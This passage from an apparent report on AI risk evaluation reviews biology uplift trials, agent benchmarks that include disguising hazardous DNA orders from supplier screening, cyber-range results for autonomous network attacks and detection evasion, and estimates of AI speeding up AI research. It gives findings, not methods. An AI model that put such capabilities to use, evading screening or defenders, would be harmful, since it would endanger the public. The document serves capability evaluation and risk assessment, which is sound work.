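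Evidence about experts comes mainly from written plans. In 2024 OpenAI had 50 biologists with PhDs and 50 students work on questions about creating a biological threat, with or without GPT-4. Accuracy on a ten-point scale was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for the experts and 0.25 points higher for the students, but neither difference was statistically significant. When Anthropic later evaluated Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists with the model scored 1.97 times as high on plans for reconstructing a virus as those with only the internet. In its 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview, experts with AI scored 0.64 on plans for a catastrophic scenario, compared with 0.37 for those without. The difference was significant, but the graders did not consider any plan fully workable.

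Nobody appears to have published a randomized laboratory trial with experts. In the closest project, OpenAI and the biosecurity start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a common laboratory protocol over several rounds of real experiments. After each round, GPT-5 analyzed the results and proposed further changes. The evaluators scored the protocol rather than the scientists, so the project shows that GPT-5 could contribute useful ideas, but not how much the same scientists would have achieved without it.

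One of the trial's authors, writing for METR, agrees that researchers should start piloting expert studies now, but says the team began with novices because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define for new research than for an established method. The author also warns that trials may underestimate real-world effects, because participants are still learning to use the models and other people may later build tools that make the models more useful. Trials are also slow, and four new frontier models came out during this one. The author proposes running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker exams are still predictive. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million estimated for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of biology questions.

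Developers use such results when deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's novice trials, which covered planning rather than laboratory work, contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Earlier uplift studies of this kind had as few as 8 to 10 participants.

### Agents at successive stages

The most recent tests give the work to AI agents. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) covers three tasks from a possible route to a hazardous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments, disguising them from the safety checks that suppliers run on orders, and programming a laboratory robot to join fragments. Biologists who could program and had PhDs or equivalent experience had up to five hours per task, and averaged 33% on design, 22% on disguise and 20% on the robot task. All eight models did better than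 the median expert on all three tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on design, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had perfect scores on the robot task. Models did worst on the disguise task, which has no published method to follow.

Each task corresponds to a stage of the route, but Liu and colleagues score them separately, and a mistake in one does not affect the next. They hope such tests can be combined to estimate success along a whole route, but three tasks do not cover it. Multiplying the scores would also assume that success at one stage is independent of success at the others, an assumption that clearly failed in the Active Site trial.

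The scores also leave out refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 refused more than half of the design problems, so its perfect score covers only the ones it attempted. If refusals had counted as failures, it would have scored below 50%. Zhang and colleagues counted them as failures when they tested models alone on Long-Form Virology. Leaving refusals out gives a better estimate of what a model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards, while counting them as failures gives a better estimate of what an ordinary user would get.

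Liu and colleagues tested the robot task in a real laboratory. OpenAI's 2025 model o4-mini-high wrote the robot's instructions from photographs and a description of the set-up. A person loaded the instructions and passed any error messages back to the model. All three attempts produced the correct DNA, a better rate than in simulation, where the model did not always check its own work. A robot can replace some of the manual skill that the Active Site novices lacked, if someone has the robot and can prepare it.

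Other developers and institutes have chosen different units:

- OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine problems in interpreting raw laboratory data, including failed experiments and unclear images. Interpretation is a single step, but one that recurs throughout a workflow, and the novices had to do it many times. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol and still has weaknesses.
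- AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test by the UK AI Security Institute in which the unit is a finished piece of software. Some developers of specialized biology models withhold details to limit misuse, and this protects less if an agent can fill in what is missing.
- The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), also from November, uses a new version of the virology test and ABC-Bench's design and disguise tasks, but not the robot task.

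### Since the summer of 2025

Rodriguez and colleagues find that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held back participants in the DNA task and handle badly written prompts better. Since about half of the people who attempted that task began lab work with an unworkable plan, better advice could raise completion noticeably. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is an optimistic guess, because the people who chose a workable plan may also have been better at lab work.

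Safeguards have changed too, though unevenly. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of difficulty getting past the models' restrictions. On ABC-Bench's disguise task, Claude Sonnet 4 never refused, while the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and two models with downloadable weights, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5, rarely refused. A new trial with unfiltered models would therefore measure more uplift than most users of the strictest products could get, but perhaps no more than someone with a downloadable model could get.

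No one appears to have repeated the Active Site trial with 2026 models, so the best laboratory evidence still describes systems that are more than a year old. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters said they would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future trial instead found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. The increase in risk is smaller than the uplift, presumably because novices are only one possible source of an outbreak and because success in a supplied laboratory leaves several other obstacles.

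## Cyberattacks: single puzzles, attack steps and whole networks

Evaluators can test a whole cyberattack workflow, because an AI agent can break into a simulated network without harming anyone. They use two main formats. In a *capture-the-flag* puzzle, the agent gets one vulnerable system and must break into it to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Each puzzle tests a narrow set of skills, and the agent either finds the flag or doesn't. A *cyber range* is a simulated network of many machines that the agent must attack in sequence, using what it gained at one step to attempt the next.

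The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses both single puzzles and simulated networks, called ranges. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes four levels of puzzle difficulty, based on the experience a person would need. The top level, "expert", means ten years or more. AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 machines, and a complete attack takes 32 steps.

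### One model, three scores

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, gives results for one Anthropic model in three units.

| Unit | Result | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Test item | Success rate on expert puzzles | 73% |
| Step | Average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones | 69% |
| Workflow | Finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts | 30% |

The 69% is an average over very different runs. Three of the ten attempts completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. The 30% is imprecise, because ten attempts give a 95% interval from about 7% to 65%. The budgets also differed, since the model could use up to 50 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) on an expert puzzle and 100 million on an attempt at the range.

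AISI's earlier study, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Its best single run also reached 22 of 32 steps.

| Unit | Best run in the earlier study | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Step | 22 of 32 | 69% |
| Hour of expert work | About 6 of an estimated 14 | 43% |
| Workflow | Not finished | 0% |

By these estimates, an expert would need about 16 minutes for each step that the agent completed and 48 minutes for each of the ten it did not. AISI later estimated that the whole range would take an expert 20 hours. If the six-hour estimate for the completed part still holds, the run covered only 30% of the work, though the agent's performance was the same.

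### Puzzles first, then steps, then completion

No model could solve expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time and was also the first model to finish The Last Ones.

| Model | Average steps on The Last Ones | Attempts that finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 1.7 with 10 million tokens | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 9.8 with 10 million tokens, 16 with 100 million | None |
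| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 22 with 100 million tokens | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version (May 2026) | Not reported | 6 of 10 |

Counting only completions would have shown no progress between August 2024 and February 2026, although the average number of steps rose almost sixfold on the same budget.

The product rule predicts this pattern. If all 32 steps are equally hard and a run ends at its first failure, an average of 1.7 completed steps implies a completion rate below one in a million. An average of 9.8 steps implies about 5%, 16 steps about 22%, and 22 steps about 46%. As the average rises, the completion rate stays close to zero at first and then climbs quickly.

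Completion rates were lower than these predictions. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps but completed none of its ten attempts. If its true completion rate were 22%, ten failures in a row would happen only 9% of the time. Harder steps near the end would explain the shortfall, and the estimates of expert time suggest that the later steps take longer. The average number of steps therefore gave an earlier warning than the completion rate did, but it made completion look closer than it was.

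The results for May 2026 come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The rise from 3 to 6 completions is weak evidence on its own, because two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The most recent models in the earlier study completed an average of 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and none got past the third. In April, Mythos Preview also failed to finish, but it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the result was not evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts.

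Such results depend partly on spending. In the earlier study, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens increased the number of steps by up to 59%. The gains showed no sign of leveling off and didn't require a more skilled operator. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.6.

### Zero Energy

The two older ranges contain weaknesses that AISI planted for agents to find. Zero Energy, which simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, has stronger security and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, whereas the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. An infrastructure fault cut short GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Twelve successes in 12 runs are still compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%.

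When two models always succeed, their completion rates are identical, so time and cost become more useful for comparing them. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per solution, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The five hours in the headline was the time of the fastest run.

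AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the public versions should give users less help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that the network's machines had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to signs of an attack. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started inside the network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the next version will separately test starting outside the network and starting inside it.

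Zero Energy therefore left out two parts of a real attack, getting in and going unnoticed. If a model managed each of these half the time and always succeeded at the rest, it would complete the whole attack 25% of the time. These rates are invented, but the one for going unnoticed may not be far off. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the AI security company Irregular scored two of the same models on single tasks.

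| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation (Irregular) | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws (Irregular) | 85% | 100% |
| Evading detection (Irregular) | 51% | 52% |
| Zero Energy, completed runs (AISI) | 0% | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra was hardly better than its predecessor at evading detection, which matters much more when someone is monitoring the network. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of open ranges released in June, found that the models of that time often set off decoys and left warning signs for defenders. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators now need active defenders in their tests, although this makes tests more expensive and their results dependent on the defenders' skill.

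The table also shows that single-task scores can reveal little about a whole attack. The gap is 6 to 15 points on the first two rows but 100 points on Zero Energy. Small differences at each step can compound into a gap this large over a long attack. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes models that handle individual tasks well but cannot put them in sequence or recover from their own errors. It concludes that task-only tests underestimate the risk. However, tests that miss those failures would make a model look more dangerous than it is.

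OpenAI's "Critical" capability threshold for cybersecurity uses the whole attack as a unit. A model reaches the threshold if, given only a high-level goal, it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target from start to finish. It also qualifies if it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models are at this level. Irregular, however, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two evaluators may have tested against different levels of security, so the rating depends partly on how secure a target must be to count as "hardened".

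### A time horizon for puzzles

AISI also turns its puzzle results into a cyber time horizon. The idea is the same as METR's, but AISI's main measure uses an 80% success rate. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per puzzle, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on puzzles like AISI's that take an expert 16 minutes. AISI timed experts on just over a third of the puzzles and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

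In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing 2.8-fold per year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months, or 5.9-fold growth per year. Leaving out any one model kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than expected from either trend.

By May, the puzzles were too easy to measure the best models. The longest takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt, and solved the sixth once AISI removed the token cap. Without the cap, success rates were so high that AISI couldn't calculate a horizon.

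Yet GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones, a network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, in only 3 of 10 attempts. If the chance of failure per hour were constant, a model that solves 95% of ten-hour puzzles would solve about 90% of 20-hour ones. An hour of work on a network appears harder for AI than an hour on a puzzle, though six puzzles and ten attempts are little evidence.

Token budgets have a large effect here too. The Decoder describes a separate cyber horizon from Lyptus Research, which is based on 291 test items and has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. Giving GPT-5.3 Codex ten million tokens instead of two million lengthened its horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At that doubling rate, the increase equals about ten months of progress.

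The choice between puzzles and ranges also changes how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, seem to lag behind the best closed ones. AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, with older closed models. On puzzles it matched models released four months earlier, but on the range The Last Ones it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI gives the range result less weight because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. Defenders care about completed attacks, so the seven-month lag is closer to what they need to know, but a cautious defender would plan for a lag of four months.

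### The cost of each stage

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed measuring how much cheaper AI makes an attack. They use a standard division of an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective. They reviewed more than 12,000 real cases of people trying to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other records of past incidents, and selected seven representative types of attack, including phishing and malware.

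For each type, they looked for bottlenecks, which they define as stages that take attackers a lot of time, effort or expertise. They drew on detailed records of past attacks and asked experts to estimate the relative cost of each stage. The next step is to test a model on the bottlenecks and measure changes in time, success rate, required skill and the number of targets an attacker could handle. The results contribute to a "cost differential score". They compare this to how statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of goods.

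The total cost of an attack is the sum of the costs of its stages, whereas the stages' probabilities of success multiply. Suppose an attack costs $100,000, with $60,000 spent on finding a new flaw and $40,000 on all the other stages. Halving the cost of the other stages lowers the total to $80,000, while halving the cost of finding the flaw lowers it to $70,000. Testing the expensive stage would therefore be more informative than testing all the others.

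Dividing the cost of an attempt by its probability of success gives the average cost per success. At a 30% completion rate, an attacker would need 3.3 attempts per success on average, and nine independent attempts would give a 96% chance of at least one success. On a cyber range, a failed attempt wastes only tokens. On a real network, it may alert defenders, who can then close off the route, so a low completion rate is much more reassuring for a well-monitored network than for an unmonitored one.

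Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests on Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025. It solved 11 of 50 capture-the-flag challenges (22%), but its success rate varied widely between skills.

| Skill | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection and attribution | 40% |
| Developing malware | 30% |
| Gathering information | 11% |
| Exploiting flaws | 6% |

They concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale, rather than giving them new abilities. The model is now far out of date, and the order of the skills seems to have reversed. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra had a perfect score for exploiting flaws but succeeded at evasion only about half the time. The two sets of tests differ, so the scores aren't directly comparable. But if the weakest skill can change in under two years, evaluators need to repeat the bottleneck analysis with each generation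 of models.

### From benchmark scores to expected harm

The nonprofit SaferAI also estimates the damage. Its report *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) contains nine risk models, each for a different kind of attack. Every model divides the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' methods. It then estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, their chance of success and the harm each successful attack causes.

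The estimates start from a model's scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Human experts judge what a given score would mean for each factor. They use the Delphi method, giving estimates over several rounds with the chance to revise them after seeing the group's answers. Language models simulating experts also produce these estimates.

An invented example shows how the factors combine.

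| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1.2 |
| Attacks per attacker per year | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of success | 5% | 6% | 1.2 |
| Harm per success | $1 million | $1.1 million | 1.1 |
| Expected annual harm | $100 million | $238 million | 2.4 |

No single factor rises by more than half, but expected harm more than doubles.

The weakest part of the method is its reliance on judgment to link benchmark scores to the four factors. Cybench consists of capture-the-flag puzzles, and AISI's results show that puzzle scores can be a poor guide to whether models complete attacks. Once the best models solve nearly every puzzle, two of them can have the same score but very different chances of getting through a network. The simulated experts don't solve this problem, because they judge from the same scores and may make the same mistakes.

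In return, the method makes predictions that evidence can contradict. SaferAI's companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives the example of a risk model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If losses don't change from one year to the next, analysts know they have to review the model. A statement that AI "significantly" increases risk is much harder to disprove.

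*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) applies the same method to capability thresholds and adds better evidence for cyberattacks, including public data on incidents and results from cyber ranges. It also attempts to apply the method to biological weapons, but concludes that the available evidence is too limited to support a numerical threshold.

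## Software and AI research: from lines of code to the pace of progress

Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research depend heavily on what people count, because research has no clear end point, unlike a simulated cyberattack, which either reaches its goal or fails. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that its researchers said they produced about four times as much as they would without AI. But METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models only about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

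### The share of code that AI writes

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have put the share at 90% or more, but that figure also counts scripts and experimental code. *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that AI generated 75% of Google's new code in April, up from 50% the previous fall, and that engineers had to approve it. The 100% in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) is the share that individual engineers reported for their own code.

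Averages across a company can hide large differences between teams. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim by Anthropic's chief executive. It concluded that AI wrote about 90% of merged lines on a minority of teams, but closer to 50% across the company.

None of these shares measures how much faster a team works. Suppose AI writes 80% of a team's code. If the engineers still write as many lines by hand as before, the team now produces five times as many lines. If the total number of lines hasn't changed, the only gain is the time the engineers save, minus the time they spend checking AI's work.

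Code per engineer is closer to a measure of speed, but it has its own problems. If engineers merge eight times as much code as in 2024 and Claude writes 80% of it, the remaining 20% is still 1.6 times an engineer's 2024 output. Engineers who have largely stopped typing code are unlikely to be writing more by hand than they did then. Anthropic explains that the remainder includes automatically generated files and some of Claude's lines that its tracking misses. It also says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

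### Time saved per coding task

METR's first trial measured time instead of code. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in the code editor Cursor.

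Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning had predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they could not appear faster by splitting up the work or writing longer code. When they could use AI, they wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work. Since that work took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour they actually worked, and a manager who counted lines would have concluded that AI made them that much more productive.

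Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to new projects or unfamiliar code. The developers in the study knew their projects very well and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. The models they used are also far out of date.

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers both estimates unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved, because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

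An invented example shows how large this bias can be. A developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI reduces the time by 4% on tasks that account for 70 of those hours and by 90% on the rest. With AI, all of the work takes about 70 hours (67.2 + 3), a saving of about 30%. If the developer submits only the first group of tasks, the trial finds a saving of 4%. Randomization cannot correct this, because it applies only to the tasks that developers submit.

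The trial also lost developers who refused to do half their work without AI, though a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. Others left tasks unfinished when they could not use AI, and those who worked on something else while an agent ran found it hard to record their time. The first trial had some of the same bias. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. The 19% figure may therefore overstate how much AI slowed developers, even in early 2025.

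### Output per researcher

Doing tasks faster is worth less if nobody would otherwise have bothered with them. METR (2026) therefore surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, asking separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For one question, respondents estimated how long they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's. For another, they estimated how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to replace them.

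The two measures differ when AI changes what people work on. If a researcher uses AI to build a chart tool in one hour instead of ten, the speed-up on that task is tenfold. But if the researcher would never have built the tool by hand, the gain is only what the tool is worth to the project.

Even the answers about value may be too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. Respondents put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, but METR's trial found a slowdown among the developers it studied around that time. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

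Anthropic's fourfold figure is the median from a March 2026 poll of 130 employees on its research teams. Respondents compared their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. That wording excludes extra projects of little value, but respondents still had to imagine working without AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat smaller. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median in February was twofold, with Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) criticized the survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, framing and lack of detail.

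Ryan Greenblatt's *My picture of the present in AI* (Redwood Research, 2026) suggests that it is better to ask people how much faster they would have to work to accept that speed-up in place of AI. Greenblatt guessed that the answer for engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic in April was 1.6 times. Asking how long their current work would take without AI might instead give 3 to 20 times.

Kwa (2026) estimates how much AI has raised researchers' output, starting from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and the new code is as useful per line as the old, a standard economic model implies that their output rose by a factor of the square root of 8, or 2.8. But AI may write longer code for the same function. If its code is 1.83 times as long, a rough estimate from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold. Also allowing for AI helping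 more with low-stakes code lowers the estimate for output to a factor of between 1.8 and 2.1. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5. Kwa is a researcher at METR, where not all colleagues agree with the analysis.

### Fixed bottlenecks

If coding takes up a share c of a project and becomes g times faster, while everything else takes as long as before, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

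1 / ((1 − c) + c/g)

If coding takes 40% of a project's time and becomes five times faster, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (0.6 + 0.08), or about 1.5. Even if coding took no time, the project would speed up by a factor of only 1.67, because the other 60% would remain. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

Anthropic has run into such a limit because its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found the same bottleneck in data from 718 firms. Coding agents raised coding productivity, but the gains did not fully carry over to software output. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

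Greenblatt estimated that a 1.6-fold speed-up in engineering raised the overall pace of AI progress by only 15% to 20%. Engineering is just part of the labor that goes into better algorithms, which also require computing power for experiments. Better algorithms are only one source of progress, along with larger training runs and more data.

Kwa uses a formula suggested by Greenblatt, in which the pace of research is proportional to

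(researcher output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With computing power held constant, a 2.8-fold rise in researcher output makes research about 1.8 times as fast. Doubling the pace would take a 3.5-fold rise. The exponents are rough guesses, but with any exponent below 1 for researcher output, the laboratory's pace of research rises by a smaller factor than its researchers' output.

### When cheap code changes the research

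The fixed-bottleneck calculation assumes that researchers carry out the same project as before. When code gets cheaper, they may instead run experiments that used to be too much trouble, or write simulations to settle questions they once argued about. Kwa's model allows for this with a number σ, which measures how easily code can substitute for other work:

increase in output = (c × g^(σ−1) + 1 − c)^(1/(σ−1))

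The formula is Amdahl's law at σ = 0 and approaches g^c as σ approaches 1. The table applies it to the same example, in which coding takes 40% of the time and becomes five times faster.

| Response to cheaper code | Time spent coding afterward | Code produced | Research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same mix of work (σ = 0) | 12% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Same share of time on coding (σ = 1) | 40% | 5 times | 1.9 times |
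| More time on coding (σ = 2) | 77% | 9.6 times | 2.6 times |

In the first row, the amount of code could never rise more than 1.67-fold, however fast coding became. Anthropic's eightfold increase is therefore good evidence that its researchers have changed what they do, unless most of the new code is padding or has little use. Some of the new code is work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years of saved labor would overstate the savings, because Anthropic would not have spent four years on those errors.

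AI agents can also take over whole projects, which removes the human steps in the middle. In an experiment Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Success meant closing the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

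The remaining bottleneck may be judgment about what to try next. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions where a researcher had gone off course and asked Claude models what they would do. A separate Claude model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. On 127 other moments, where the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The 64% is useful for comparing models, but it comes from moments that Anthropic selected because the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Anthropic also reported that large gaps remained in Claude's judgment about which goals to pursue.

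### The pace of a whole laboratory

METR's assessment of Anthropic measured how quickly the company's models improved, rather than adding up tasks. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index combining benchmark results had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from other developers gave 1.4.

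METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone made progress 1.8 times as fast. That matches Kwa's result, but partly by luck, because the two use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with the recent past, when Anthropic's researchers already had AI tools, while Kwa compared researchers with AI to researchers without it.

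The index covers well-specified tasks, so models could improve twice as fast on it without improving twice as fast at choosing research problems. Outsiders also cannot check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

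Small differences near a factor of two matter because Anthropic has tied a capability threshold to a doubling. In August, Anthropic said in the public version of a document that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the document's indicators.

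A laboratory can speed up this much while its models are still worse than its researchers. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 rates the model well below the company's own researchers and engineers. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that the next version, Mythos 5.2, could fully automate AI research. According to Lorica, though, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Computing power limits research, but Kwa notes that it is tripling every year, which by the formula above would multiply the speed of research by about 1.6 each year even if researchers got no further help from AI.

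## Which unit fits which decision

A score is useful for a decision only if a different score would justify a different choice. A government choosing whom to retrain, a firm reorganizing an office and a developer deciding whether to release a model need different facts, but they often rely on whichever figure people are already citing.

### Choosing whom to retrain

A retraining program needs to know which workers are likely to lose their jobs and which of them would struggle to find another. The unit that best fits this decision is the individual worker, with their own tasks, savings, skills and location. The usual substitute is an occupation's average exposure, and the choice of exposure index can reverse who gets help. The ILO reports that Frey and Osborne's scores correlate with wages at −0.56, whereas the newer ratings by Eloundou and colleagues correlate at +0.42. A program would therefore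 mostly reach low-paid workers if it followed Frey and Osborne's scores, but favor well-paid workers if it followed the newer ratings.

Hardship depends on workers' capacity to adapt as well as their exposure. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Manning and colleagues that combined exposure with an index of that capacity, covering savings, transferable skills, age and ability to move. Highly exposed workers tended to be better placed to adapt, although some occupations and regions had high exposure and low capacity. Suppose an analyst has a 20% chance of losing her job and would need three months to find a similar one, while a clerk has a 10% chance and would need a year. The expected time out of work is 0.6 months for the analyst and 1.2 months for the clerk, even though the clerk is less likely to lose her job.

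A list of exposed occupations also omits people who lose out indirectly. According to the ILO, many exposed jobs in administration, law and finance share skills and career paths with a wide range of other jobs, so a shock to them can spread to those other jobs. Manual, care and craft jobs have fewer such links.

Skills are a better unit for deciding what a training course should teach, but skill scores can't show which workers should get a place on it. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* accepts exposure scores as a rough guide for targeting support until governments collect better data on individual workers, but it calls the scores conjecture rather than measurement.

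### Preparing for job losses

A ministry budgeting for unemployment benefits needs to know how many jobs employers will cut, and when. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, aleximas argues that average exposure is a poor guide to this, because a firm gains much more from automating the last remaining task in a job than from automating one of twenty tasks.

A hypothetical firm pays 200 people $60,000 a year each, or $12 million in total, to do the same job. Automating one task in that job costs $10 million. If the task is one of twenty equal tasks, the firm saves at most $600,000 a year and needs about 17 years to recover the cost. If it is the only task that people still do, the firm saves the full $12 million a year and recovers the cost in ten months.

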